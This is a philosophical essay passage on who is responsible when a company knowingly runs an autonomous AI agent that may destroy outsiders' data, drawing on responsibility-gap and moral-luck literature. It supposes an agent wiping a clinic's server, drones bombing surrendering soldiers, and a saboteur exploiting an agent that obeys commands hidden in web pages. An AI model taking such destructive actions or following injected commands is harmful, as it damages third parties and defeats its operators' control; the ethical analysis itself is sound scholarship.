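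Some people may think that a tiger's keeper is less responsible because the tiger acts on its own impulses. That reason doesn't apply to a demolition blaster, whose materials have no impulses. Suppose she brings down an old chimney, knowing that dust will cover the nearby houses and that about one blast in fifty throws masonry further than planned. The chimney falls where she intended, but the dust ruins one neighbour's fresh paint and a brick goes through another neighbour's roof. The owner of the roof has as much right to an explanation as the owner of the paint, although the blaster expected the dust and hoped to avoid the brick. She might tell the owner of the paint that she had warned everyone about the dust and offered to pay for cleaning, and the owner of the roof that she had hung nets round the chimney and cleared the street to twice the usual distance.

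The blaster can calculate how a chimney will fall, and the keeper can draw on long experience of tigers and cages. The company has no comparable theory of its agent and only a few months' experience of it. This makes switching the agent on harder to defend, though the company may claim that it makes its position more excusable. The blaster can use her knowledge to reduce the danger and to show her neighbours that she did. The company would need to limit the damage in some other way, for example by keeping the agent off outside machines.

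In her doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) argues more broadly that people who delegate a task to an autonomous system are responsible for what it then does, even if they could neither control nor foresee the particular act. In one of her examples, a care home uses robots that help residents to stand and that adapt to each resident's preferences. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Porter traces the injury both to the people who delegated the task to the robot on the spot and to those who designed and approved it. Whether they are also to blame depends on whether they were negligent, whether they considered moral values when assessing the risk, and whether the purpose of using the robot justified that risk.

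Porter includes harms that nobody was negligent in failing to foresee, so she has to make an exception to the usual rule that responsibility requires control and knowledge. Premise 4 is easier to defend because the operator knew of the danger and controlled the decision to start the system. However, philosophers such as Robert Sparrow and Andreas Matthias doubt that this kind of control is enough for responsibility.

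### A saboteur takes over the system

Suppose a saboteur steals the password to the company's agent and uses the agent to wipe the clinic's server. The agent neither did what the company intended nor went wrong by itself. This is a problem for premise 5, which allows only those two possibilities.

The company's critics could define a departure as anything the company did not intend, which makes premise 5 true by definition. But premise 4 then becomes doubtful, because the company knew that its agent might stray but may not have known that anyone could seize it. If a departure is only a case where the system itself goes wrong, premise 4 is safe but premise 5 is false. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the operator is responsible for the damage from a takeover if it knowingly ran that risk too. If the security staff had warned that the agent obeys commands hidden in web pages,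 and the company connected it to the web anyway, the company is responsible when someone exploits this weakness. If the saboteur defeated sound protections by a method that nobody knew of, and the company had left no other known danger for him to exploit, it can fairly say that the attack was somebody else's doing.

Courts similarly often treat another person's free and deliberate act as breaking the link between earlier carelessness and the harm, but not where the earlier duty was to guard against that very act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out for about two hours and left the door unlocked. A thief stole jewellery, and the Court of Appeal held the decorator liable. In the elephant case, according to Quimbee's *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus, Ltd*, the circus had to pay even though it had forbidden dogs and Mrs Behrens's own manager brought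 one in. That is a weaker parallel to sabotage, since the manager did not mean the elephant to hurt anyone.

A saboteur's act can relieve the company of responsibility, but the agent's own act cannot, because other people can ask the saboteur for his reasons, blame him and make him pay for the damage. For the same reason, parents are not responsible for a burglary by their grown-up daughter, although every parent knows that a child may turn out badly. Porter thinks that today's autonomous systems are not moral agents, but that future ones might be, and that they could then carry a very small share of the responsibility alongside the people who use them.

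A saboteur may be fully to blame for wiping the clinic's records while the company is fully to blame for leaving the agent unprotected. But because the attack was his act, the company has to answer only for the opening it gave him, not for the whole attack. If he could have attacked the clinic just as easily from his own laptop, the company contributed little. It contributed more if it should have blocked the agent's outside connections after the trials and doing so would also have stopped him.

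### Earlier versions of the idea

Medieval church lawyers had a stricter rule for wrongdoers. Jońca (2022), in *Telum manu fugiens and Involuntary Homicide in Medieval Canon Law*, quotes the canonist Bernard of Pavia's maxim that a person engaged in an unlawful act is responsible for everything that follows from it. Bernard thought lawful acts done with care were blameless. Miranda Montecinos quotes a commentary on the papal laws of 1234 that makes the same distinction for accidental killings. Someone who kills while doing something lawful with proper care is treated as if he had not killed, but someone who kills while doing something unlawful is always responsible, however careful he was.

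Later writers found this too harsh. The sixteenth-century cardinal Cajetan imagined a cleric who is forbidden to ride but goes riding anyway, without permission or need. The horse bolts for a reason nobody could have foreseen and kills someone. Cajetan held that the cleric incurs a church penalty and some guilt, but is guilty of homicide only if the forbidden ride was a mortal sin of a kind that tends to lead to death.

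The medieval rule depends on whether the act was unlawful, while the present argument depends on whether the operator knew it was dangerous. Under the present argument, the cleric answers for the death only if he knew that riding this horse put people in danger, whether or not he was banned from riding. A company that breaks no law and takes every precaution has nothing to answer for under the medieval rule, but under the present argument it still owes the clinic an explanation.

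Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1820) comes nearer to premise 4. In an addition to section 119, taken from his lectures, Hegel considers an arsonist whose fire spreads further than he intended. Hegel argues that the arsonist cannot blame bad luck, because "To act is to expose oneself to bad luck", and anyone who acts has to reckon with the outside world. The arsonist lights only a small piece of wood, but he should know that fire spreads, even if he cannot foresee where it will go.

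Taken alone, that remark would make people responsible for almost anything that followed from their acts. Hegel limits it in the preceding sections. In section 115 he distinguishes being responsible for an event, in the sense of having contributed to it, from being someone to whom the event can be imputed. In section 117 he says that a deed can be imputed to people only as far as they knew what they were doing, so Oedipus, who killed his father without knowing who he was, cannot be accused of parricide. In section 118 he says that people may disown the remote consequences that outside forces attach to their acts. In section 116 he says that damage done by a person's property is chargeable to the owner only "to some extent", because owners can control their things only as far as the nature of those things allows.

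Hegel was describing human action in general, but this argument concerns only people who knowingly run a dangerous system, so it doesn't depend on a general theory of which consequences belong to an act. The reason for holding someone responsible for a dangerous possession is also different. The company is responsible because it chose to run the agent knowing the danger, and it would be responsible even if it had rented the agent from someone else.

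The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised similar concerns about learning machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He reported that machines could learn to beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, and concluded that their makers do not completely control them. People might not understand what such a machine was doing until long after it had finished. Being able to switch it off would not be enough, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared this to a nerve disorder in which patients cannot stay on their feet, although their muscles work, because they cannot feel the position of their limbs.

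Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time should first be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. In one of his examples, a machine runs a bottle factory for maximum output until the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy. The machine followed its instructions but did not do what the owner intended, so any damage to outsiders would fall under premise 4. Wiener did not discuss who is responsible if such a machine does harm. His advice would also not be enough for the company, because its agent may stray even from a well-chosen purpose.

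His point about speed affects how we should read premise 2. If the agent can wipe a server in a few seconds, an engineer with a stop button has no real chance to prevent the damage. So the company's freedom to refrain has to be its freedom not to switch the agent on, or to switch it off before anything goes wrong.

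## Whether loss of control leaves nobody responsible

Under premise 4, controlling the decision to run its agent is enough to make the company responsible. Several philosophers of technology disagree. They argue that people are responsible only for what they control, and that nobody controls what a learning machine does. So when such a machine causes harm, there may be no human who can fairly be held responsible. They call this a responsibility gap.

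### Machines that go on learning

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term "responsibility gap". Matthias starts from the usual division of responsibility between manufacturers and users. A manual describes how a machine behaves in normal use. Because users can then predict the machine, they can control it, and so they become responsible for it. A man who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects a candle to explode.

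Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over a machine that goes on learning in use to be responsible for what it does, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust. He gives the example of a lift system in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer could not have ruled out errors either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias doesn't think people can avoid the problem by giving up such machines, since tasks such as traffic control and planetary exploration are too complex for fixed programs.

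Matthias deals with known dangers only in passing. One example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in areas without an experienced pathologist. Its makers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias writes that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if people clearly knew the machine's limits beforehand. He adds in a note that society as a whole has decided to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. In another note he considers whether statistical prediction might restore control. He thinks a statistic such as 97% of lifts running within 1% of their best performance doesn't help to decide who is responsible, because it doesn't rule out errors.

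The statistic is more useful than Matthias allows. The company's engineers cannot use a failure rate to stop a particular deletion, but the directors can use it to decide whether to run the agent at all. So his argument may excuse the company for failing to stop the agent without excusing its decision to switch the agent on. In the cancer program, too, somebody decided to accept the false alarms. Matthias says society did, but the company's directors made their decision alone, without the clinic. His claim that people cannot do without learning machines does not excuse a company that had an alternative.

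### A commander who knows that the weapon may choose wrongly

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that the machine has not malfunctioned, fully understands the situation, and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the machine does it. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed.

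Sparrow considers three candidates: the programmers, the people who send the machine into battle, and the machine itself. The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to the people who use it anyway. Even without a warning, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have left their care. He argues that the machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires real suffering. A machine that could suffer as people do would be a moral person, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in place of soldiers.

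That leaves the commander, who knows that the weapon may choose the wrong target and sends it anyway. Sparrow allows that if the machine's autonomy means only that people cannot always predict it, using it may be similar enough to firing long-range artillery, where a commander accepts the risk that some shells will land off target and remains responsible if they kill the wrong people. But Sparrow finds this a peculiar way to treat weapons that their makers advertise as smart, because such weapons are supposed to choose their own targets. If they do, the commander's orders influence their actions without determining them, and beyond some degree of autonomy it is no longer fair to hold the commander responsible for the deaths.

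Sparrow therefore comes close to accepting premise 4 for a machine that is merely unpredictable, and in 2007 he thought existing weapons were still of that kind. The commander knows of the danger in either case, and on this view he is relieved of responsibility only if the machine makes a real choice. Sparrow concedes that the sense in which it "could" choose the wrong target must remain "somewhat mysterious". It is far from obvious that the company's agent makes such choices when it deletes data for no reason anyone can find.

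Even if the system does make a choice, that choice may not relieve the company of responsibility. A saboteur's choice can, because people can hold the saboteur to account, but they can't do that with the weapon in Sparrow's example. The commander who sent the weapon could answer that blame doesn't have to fall on anybody, and that it is unfair to punish him for what he could not control even when there is no one else to punish. That is a good answer to anyone who blames him only because there is nobody else to blame, but a weaker one to someone who blames him for what he knew and chose. He could be guilty of sending out a weapon that he knew might massacre prisoners without being guilty of ordering the massacre.

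Having a person approve each attack would not always remove the difficulty either. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark nearby aircraft as friends or enemies. The pilot makes the final decision, but if the display is wrong, he may kill the wrong people through no fault of his own. An engineer at the company who approves each of the agent's commands based on the agent's own summary would be in a similar position.

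### Child soldiers and learner drivers

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. But children do not fully understand the moral significance of killing, so it would be wrong to punish them as adults. He thinks machines may come to be in the same position, with too much autonomy for others to be responsible for their actions and too little to be responsible themselves.

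*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015) draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries over some 25 years. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Because Kony wanted unjust killings, they add a more ordinary case. An adult who gives a learner driver the keys and lets her drive alone is negligent, even if she is nearly competent.

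Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps sometimes occur. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller say that if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen anything like it, nobody was fully morally responsible for the death. Kony and the adult with the car keys, by contrast, knew what they were handing over and to whom. A company that has read its trial report is much more like the adult with the keys than like the boys' parents.

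### Which failures are tolerable

Simpson and Müller think the more important question is how reliable a machine has to be, which they call the tolerance level. Their first example is a bridge built for vehicles of up to 5 tons. If a 7-ton truck brings it down, the driver is responsible. If it falls because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the builders are responsible. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, it may be nobody's fault, because strengthening the bridge against such a flood might have wasted money that people needed elsewhere.

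For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product is safe enough. Suppose morality requires that the anti-malarial drug mefloquine cause hallucinations in no more than 1 in 1,000 patients. One patient's hallucinations may be among the few that this standard allows. Simpson and Müller hold that the company selling the drug is still responsible for them, because it knows the drug can cause serious harm. In their view, the company may owe the patient compensation, but it is not to blame if the drug is as safe as morality requires. They call this a blameworthiness gap. The company's position is very similar to the one described in premise 4, since it knew of the danger but could not tell whom the drug would harm.

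The standard cannot simply be the fewest expected deaths. Simpson and Müller take an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts everyone's risk to 1 in a million, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. That leaves 11 expected deaths, 1 in the large group and 10 in the small one, but it makes a million people less safe for the sake of the others.

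Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions for using autonomous weapons. Civilians on the other side must face a lower risk than they would from an all-human army, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. They compare these civilians to villagers living below a new dam. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off as long as it is less likely to drown them than the floods it prevents.

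The company's agent fails the first condition. When people maintained the network, it posed little or no danger to the clinic. The agent adds a danger to the clinic, but the company gets the savings. An agent that also protected the clinic's server from attackers might meet the condition if it prevented more damage to the clinic than it caused.

Opacity makes the test harder to apply. A drug company can count side effects across thousands of patients, but the operator of a new agent may have only a few months of trials, and the next version of the agent may behave differently. An operator that can't estimate the failure rate can't claim that the rate is tolerable. The comparison with human armies also assumes that the war would have happened anyway. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that robots might make going to war too easy, in which case civilians could be worse off even if each battle were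 safer for them.

### Control over a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) grants for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and asks what a commander controls. On his definition, it is enough for control over an outcome that the person can give an order such that the outcome occurs in every relevantly similar situation if she gives it and in none if she doesn't.

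In Himmelreich's example, a drone ordered to attack legitimate targets wrongly classifies surrendering soldiers as legitimate and bombs them. The commander does not control whether it bombs those soldiers, since under the same order in a similar situation it might have classified them correctly. But she does control whether people in the area face a risk of wrongful bombing, because they would not face it if she kept the drone on the ground. Himmelreich restricts the claim to commanders who have a real choice about deploying the weapon, and premise 2 requires the same of operators.

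On this definition, the company controls whether the clinic is exposed to its agent, but not whether the agent deletes the clinic's records. Himmelreich also lets one outcome cover several possible events, so the loss of any outsider's data can count as a single outcome. Over three years of running the agent, at least one such loss is almost certain, but the definition requires the outcome to occur in every relevantly similar situation. The company therefore comes very close to controlling whether its agent harms somebody, without quite meeting the definition, and it doesn't control who is harmed.

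The company might point out that dozens of other firms run the same agent, so the clinic would have been in danger anyway. That would mean the company did not control whether the clinic was exposed to agents of that kind, but it still controlled whether the clinic was exposed to its own agent.

A critic can accept all this and still say that the company is responsible for the risk but not for the lost records. Himmelreich claims only that control over the risk is part of what makes a commander responsible. The rest has to come from the connection between the risk and the harm. Because of that connection, the company cannot be responsible for the risk without also being responsible for the lost records, just as the tiger's keeper could not be responsible for keeping the tiger but not for the mauling.

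### The drunk driver

A driver who is too drunk to steer has little control over his car when he hits a child. People hold him responsible because he had control earlier, when he chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this "tracing". Porter points out that the driver is responsible for his loss of control both because he caused it by drinking and because he set off in spite of it. An operator can likewise give up control by choosing a system that works without supervision, and then switch it on anyway.

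In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), the philosopher Manuel Vargas objected that the earlier decision often came too soon for the person to foresee what would follow. His best-known example is Jeff, a manager who is rude and callous to the employees he has to lay off. Jeff is like this because at fifteen he set out to become a jerk, hoping to attract girls. Most people would blame him for how he treats the employees. But at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen that he would one day lay people off, so tracing does not seem to explain why he is to blame. Vargas thought such cases were common and that philosophers relied on tracing too much.

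John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Vargas had described the result in too much detail. The young Jeff could not foresee the layoffs, but he could foresee that a jerk would treat people badly. The House of Lords reasoned the same way about the burned boy in Edinburgh, whose injury was foreseeable in kind though not in detail. Vargas's objection is therefore serious in the case of a company whose trials gave no hint of danger. It has little force in the case of the drunk driver, who knows that drunk drivers hit people, or of a company that has watched its agent delete outsiders' data.

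Porter's argument from delegation is a version of tracing that also covers unforeseeable harm. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting deliberately gives up control over the details, because she delegates to be spared them, so she can't use her lack of control as an excuse. Porter identifies three features of delegation: the manager starts the task, the assistant takes her place in doing it, and she authorises him to do so. Starting something isn't enough by itself, since a person who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. Porter argues that when all three features are present and the assistant is an autonomous system, what the system does is attributable to the person who delegated, as if she had done it herself.

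But people who act for themselves also have an excuse when they cause harm they could not have foreseen. If the manager had booked the room in person and its ceiling had fallen without warning, few people would blame her. If we treat the assistant's act as hers, she has the same excuse. Porter partly allows for this, since she treats blame as a separate question. So delegation shows why giving up control is no excuse, but foresight may still matter to blame.

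She leaves operators who knowingly take too great a risk out of her main inquiry because she thinks their case is easy. For example, she considers a manufacturer obviously to blame if it removes a critical safety mechanism to improve performance, knowing that this makes harm more likely.

### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm from AI usually leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to call this bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. Kiener holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything they should have done.

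He supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, but didn't, has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The lorry driver had reason not to hit the child. He can no longer act on that reason, but he can do the next best thing, which includes explaining to the parents what happened and assuring them that he took care.

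Many people can meet Kiener's two conditions when an AI system causes harm. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. On Kiener's view, Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because answerability is not divided among the people involved. The designer of a faulty backup system that never came into operation would not be answerable, because that system did not help to cause the crash.

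This creates a new problem, because the victims of a crash cannot question every engineer, tester, regulator and executive involved, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. The problem is less severe when some of them knew of the danger. It is not arbitrary for the clinic to turn first to the company that read the trial report and ran the agent anyway. How far the agent's developer shares the blame depends on what it knew and did.

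David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, rejects Kiener's view that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement that the driver either stands by or has reason to revise. The operator of a system known to be dangerous is answerable on either view. In running the agent, the company judged that the savings were worth the risk to outsiders, and after the loss it can either defend that judgement or change it.

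### Taking responsibility by declaring it

Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have each argued that people can make themselves responsible for something just by declaring it. According to Enoch, the lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but he can take responsibility and ought to. Kiener earlier applied the idea to autonomous weapons, where an officer in the right position might take responsibility for the harm they do. The usual objection is that a declaration cannot create responsibility where there was none.

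Kiener can now reply that the people involved were already answerable. When one of them steps forward, others can put their questions to her without unfairly singling her out. This account fits well with the case of a chief executive who tells the clinic to bring its complaints to her.

A declaration of responsibility can settle who will explain the harm, and perhaps who will pay for it, but who deserves blame depends on what people knew and did before the harm occurred. Volunteering to take responsibility does not make a junior engineer reckless, or make the directors who ignored the trial report any less so. The company also cannot escape responsibility by keeping quiet.

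### Whether a gap would matter

Kiener observes that few writers explain why a responsibility gap would be a serious problem. In a 2022 article, Peter Königs argued that it might not be. He examined two main worries, that gaps would have bad consequences and that they would violate the rules of just war, and found neither convincing. Some of the bad consequences do have other remedies. For instance, a government can discourage carelessness by making operators pay for damage whether or not anyone was at fault.

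John Danaher went further in the same year and argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which they will wrong somebody whatever they do, as when two patients need the last bed in intensive care. Leaving such a choice to a machine might spare a doctor heavy guilt. The company could have avoided endangering anyone by keeping its human staff, so its choice was not tragic in this sense.

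Sparrow's and Kiener's arguments can both be used to answer Königs. Sparrow thinks that bereaved relatives are owed the reasons for a death, which money does not provide. Kiener argues that people who cause harm and then brush it off wrong the victim further by showing disrespect. Even if a public fund repaid all the money the clinic lost, the clinic would still not know why the company had thought it acceptable to put the clinic's records at risk.

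Himmelreich instead doubts that a responsibility gap is bad in itself. On his definition, a gap arises when something that can act but cannot be responsible does what a responsible human would have had to answer for. He notes that this includes the actions of animals. If a wild bear mauls a hiker, nobody is responsible, though a human attacker would be, and few people find that morally troubling. However, the bear differs from the agent because nobody put it where it could hurt someone.

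Some philosophers doubt that anyone ever deserves blame. Derk Pereboom argues that people lack the control over their characters and choices that deserving blame would require. If he is right, the problem is not specific to machines, because a human attacker would not deserve blame either. But Pereboom still thinks it makes sense to ask wrongdoers to explain themselves, so that they can reform, make peace with their victims and become less dangerous to others. The company would still have to answer to the clinic, although no one at the company would deserve to suffer.

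### Gaps that remain when the danger was known

Philosophers have used the word "gap" for several different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Knowing about a danger beforehand affects these gaps differently.

A culpability gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. If the operator knew of the danger and had no good reason to run the risk, there is no gap. If the operator had a good reason and took proper care, nobody may be to blame, but the same can be true when a bridge fails in a flood, so the gap isn't due to the machine being opaque. The gap Matthias had in mind requires a kind of danger that nobody had reason to expect, such as an agent that had only ever deleted data sending messages to patients in a doctor's name.

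A smaller gap in culpability can remain even when the danger was known. A technician who wiped the clinic's server on purpose would be guilty of deliberate destruction, but a company whose agent wiped it is usually guilty of recklessness at most. Himmelreich mentions what Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but can find nobody guilty of it. The relatives of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers might feel this way even if a court convicted the commander of recklessly sending out the aircraft, because nobody would have been convicted of the massacre.

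Courts may face separate difficulties, because a case may not meet the fixed definition of a crime or legal claim. HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, accepts that autonomous weapons may leave a gap in legal responsibility, but denies that their unpredictability leaves a gap in moral responsibility.

The gap in moral accountability arises when people cannot understand or explain what happened. The company can tell the clinic why it ran the agent, what it knew and which precautions it took. It cannot explain why the agent picked the clinic's server, even though it knew the agent was dangerous. A public accountability gap is similar, except that a public body owes the explanation to citizens. If a tax office ran the agent and it deleted people's records, officials could defend their decision to use it and still be unable to explain why it deleted those particular records.

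A gap in active responsibility arises beforehand, when the people working with a system do not know their duties or lack the motivation to carry them out. In the company, every engineer might assume that somebody else was watching the agent. An operator that knows of the danger can prevent this by deciding who will watch the agent, who may stop it and who will warn outsiders if it escapes. An operator that switches the agent on without assigning these duties is also responsible for the resulting confusion among its staff.

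## Whether a good outcome clears the operator

Suppose a second company buys the same agent. It runs the same trials, gets the same results and starts the agent on the same morning, also to save wages. In March the first company's agent wipes the clinic's records. The second company's agent could have done the same to a dentist's server, but it works all year and no outsider loses anything. Although the two boards knew the same things and made the same choice, most people would be much angrier with the first company. The second might cite its year without harm to outsiders as proof that it was right to run the agent.

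Philosophers use the term "outcome luck" for the part of a result that people did not control but that others judge them by anyway. They disagree about whether it affects how much blame anyone deserves.

### Nagel's drivers

In *Moral Luck*, Thomas Nagel starts from the idea that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not control. If a woman steps on your toes, you stop blaming her once you learn that a stranger pushed her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the control principle and adds the corollary that it is wrong to judge two people differently when the only differences between them were beyond their control.

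Ordinary judgements often seem to break this rule. In one of Nagel's examples, a driver who has not had his brakes checked recently fails to stop in time and kills a child who has run into the road. He will blame himself for the death, though he would have blamed himself only slightly for neglecting the brakes if no child had appeared. A drunk driver who swerves on to an empty pavement commits a much less serious offence than one who swerves in the same way and kills a pedestrian. Nagel also imagines a parent who has left a baby in the bath with the water running. As he runs upstairs, he knows that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned, and has merely been careless if it has not. Nagel takes this as a sign that such judgements are more than passing emotions, since the parent can make them before he knows the result.

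Nagel was unwilling to give up either the principle or the judgements. Luck also affects the situations people face and the characters they have. A man who left Germany on business in 1930 and led a harmless life in Argentina might have become a concentration camp officer had he stayed. If we never blamed people for anything that depended on luck, we could blame them for almost nothing. Nagel thought the problem had no satisfactory solution.

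The control principle does not help the second company, though, because its board controlled the decision to run the agent. If the damage was too much a matter of chance to add to the first company's blame, then the lack of damage cannot reduce the second company's blame, for the same reason.

### Gauguin's gamble

Nagel was replying to Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "moral luck" in a 1976 essay reproduced by Information Philosopher. Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family in a grim situation so that he can paint in Tahiti. The painter cares about their claims on him and cannot know whether he will become a great artist. Williams argues that only success can justify the choice, and that no rule could have justified it in advance. A rule that excused anyone convinced of his own greatness would reward self-delusion. Requiring the conviction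 to be reasonable would be absurd, because the painter has nobody he could sensibly ask.

Williams says that even if Gauguin's paintings turn out well, the people he hurt are not obliged to accept his justification. The second company might compare itself to a successful Gauguin, but the dentist would have no more reason to be satisfied by its savings than Gauguin's family would by his paintings.

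Williams also distinguishes between kinds of luck. If Gauguin goes to Tahiti and paints badly, he was wrong about himself. If an injury on the way stops him from painting again, nobody finds out whether he was wrong. Suppose the second company's agent tried to get into the dentist's server and failed because the server was switched off for repairs. That luck would come from outside, like the injury, and would not show that the board had judged the agent well.

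A company also has less need than Gauguin to wait for the result to justify its decision. It can explain why it needs the agent, what the trials showed and how it will protect outsiders, and other people can assess those reasons before anything happens. Nagel accepts that success can justify some gambles, such as a revolution against a tyrant, but adds that some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right".

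### More to blame them for, or more blame

Michael Zimmerman accepts the control principle and tries to explain why the two companies still seem different. He separates the scope of responsibility (what a person is responsible for) from its degree (how responsible the person is). On his view, the first company is to blame for running the risk and for the lost records, while the second is to blame only for running the risk. But he holds that they are equally blameworthy, because chance alone made the first company responsible for more.

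Lamond, in *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, examines a similar view held by Andrew Simester, a theorist of criminal law. Simester does not rely on the control principle. He thinks a man who shoots someone dead has enough control over the death to be blamed for it, even though the gun might have jammed. But he thinks the degree of blame depends only on how badly the person responded to the reasons against acting, which is settled by the time he acts. On this view, a court may convict one gunman of murder and another of attempted murder, but they deserve the same punishment if only luck separated them.

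One of Simester's arguments is that praise works the same way. Jane sends Keith roses to cheer him up, but the florist delivers them to the wrong address. Simester says Jane deserves as much praise as if she had succeeded. Lamond replies that she deserves full credit for sending the roses, no matter where they went, but there would have been more to praise if she had cheered Keith up. Zimmerman could answer that there would only have been one more thing to praise her for, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

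Matthew Talbert's 2024 argument is harder to answer. Suppose the two companies' agents wipe the same server in the same second, and either agent alone would have wiped it. Theories of causation differ on how much each agent contributed, but it would be odd if we had to settle that dispute before judging how badly each board had behaved. Talbert concludes that a person's causal contribution to a result does not affect how blameworthy they are, and so neither does the result.

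Zimmerman extends his view to people who never get the chance to act. In his example of two assassins, described in *Moral Luck Defended* (Hanna, 2012), George shoots his target. Georg would have done the same, but a truck blocks his line of sight. Zimmerman holds that Georg is as blameworthy as George, because he would have killed if he had been able to. By the same reasoning, a third company that would have run the agent if the seller had not gone bankrupt before filling its order is as blameworthy as the other two.

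Hanna finds this implausible. He imagines Jimmy, who has promised his wife to stop eating at the local McDonald's. Jimmy knows that he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he takes another route. Zimmerman's principle seems to make him as blameworthy as someone who broke the promise, even though he has worked to keep it. Hanna concludes that we should give up the corollary about comparing people, but can keep the basic idea that people answer only for what depends on their control.

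The case for blaming the first two companies equally survives Hanna's criticism if it rests on Simester's reason. Both boards weighed the risk to other people's data against their own savings and decided to take it. The third board may have been just as willing, but it never exposed anyone to the agent.

### Why people blame the unlucky one more

In *The Case Against Moral Luck* (2007), David Enoch and Andrei Marmor argue that outcome luck makes no difference to what people deserve and that the opposite impression can be explained away. On this view, our harsher response to the first company is mistaken if we treat it as a judgement about blame.

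In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, Wolf (2001) suggests several reasons why people might make that mistake. They seldom hear about carelessness that harms nobody. They often cannot tell how careless someone was, so they treat the harm as a clue. People who are grieving or angry also look for somebody to blame. Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery support the second explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants who compared two cases that differed only in their outcome tended to blame both people equally. Participants who read only one case blamed the person more when the outcome was bad, almost entirely because they also thought the person had been more negligent.

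Such a guess can be reasonable when we have little other evidence. If a clinic knows only that a company's agent wiped its server, it has some reason to suspect the company of carelessness. We don't need to guess about the two companies, because we know that both boards read the same report.

Robert Hartman argues in *In Defense of Moral Luck* that luck in results, circumstances and character can partly determine how blameworthy a person is. Philosophers who accept all three kinds of luck can fairly ask those who reject only luck in results why we may blame the camp officer more than his double in Argentina, although luck separated them, but may not blame the driver who killed the child more than the driver who met no child. One reply is that the officer chose to do terrible things and his double did not, whereas the two drivers made the same choice. But anyone who relies on the control principle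 alone cannot give that reply, because the officer did not control whether he would face that choice.

Zipursky (2008) gives another defence of outcome luck in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*. He distinguishes a duty not to act in ways that might injure people, which both companies broke, from a duty not to injure them, which only the first company broke. He thinks blame depends partly on the fault a person's conduct expresses and partly on whether a bad event counts as something the person did. The two boards' conduct expresses the same fault, but only the first company wiped the clinic's records, so on his view that company is open to a more severe response.

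Wolf considers a simpler argument of this kind, that the unlucky driver did something worse because he ran over a child, and calls it a linguistic trick. The two drivers' actions differ only because of events outside their control, so the argument works only if we already accept that such events can affect blame. Zipursky is aware of this problem and says that his case does not depend on how we describe actions. He thinks the clinic is entitled to respond to an injury it has actually suffered.

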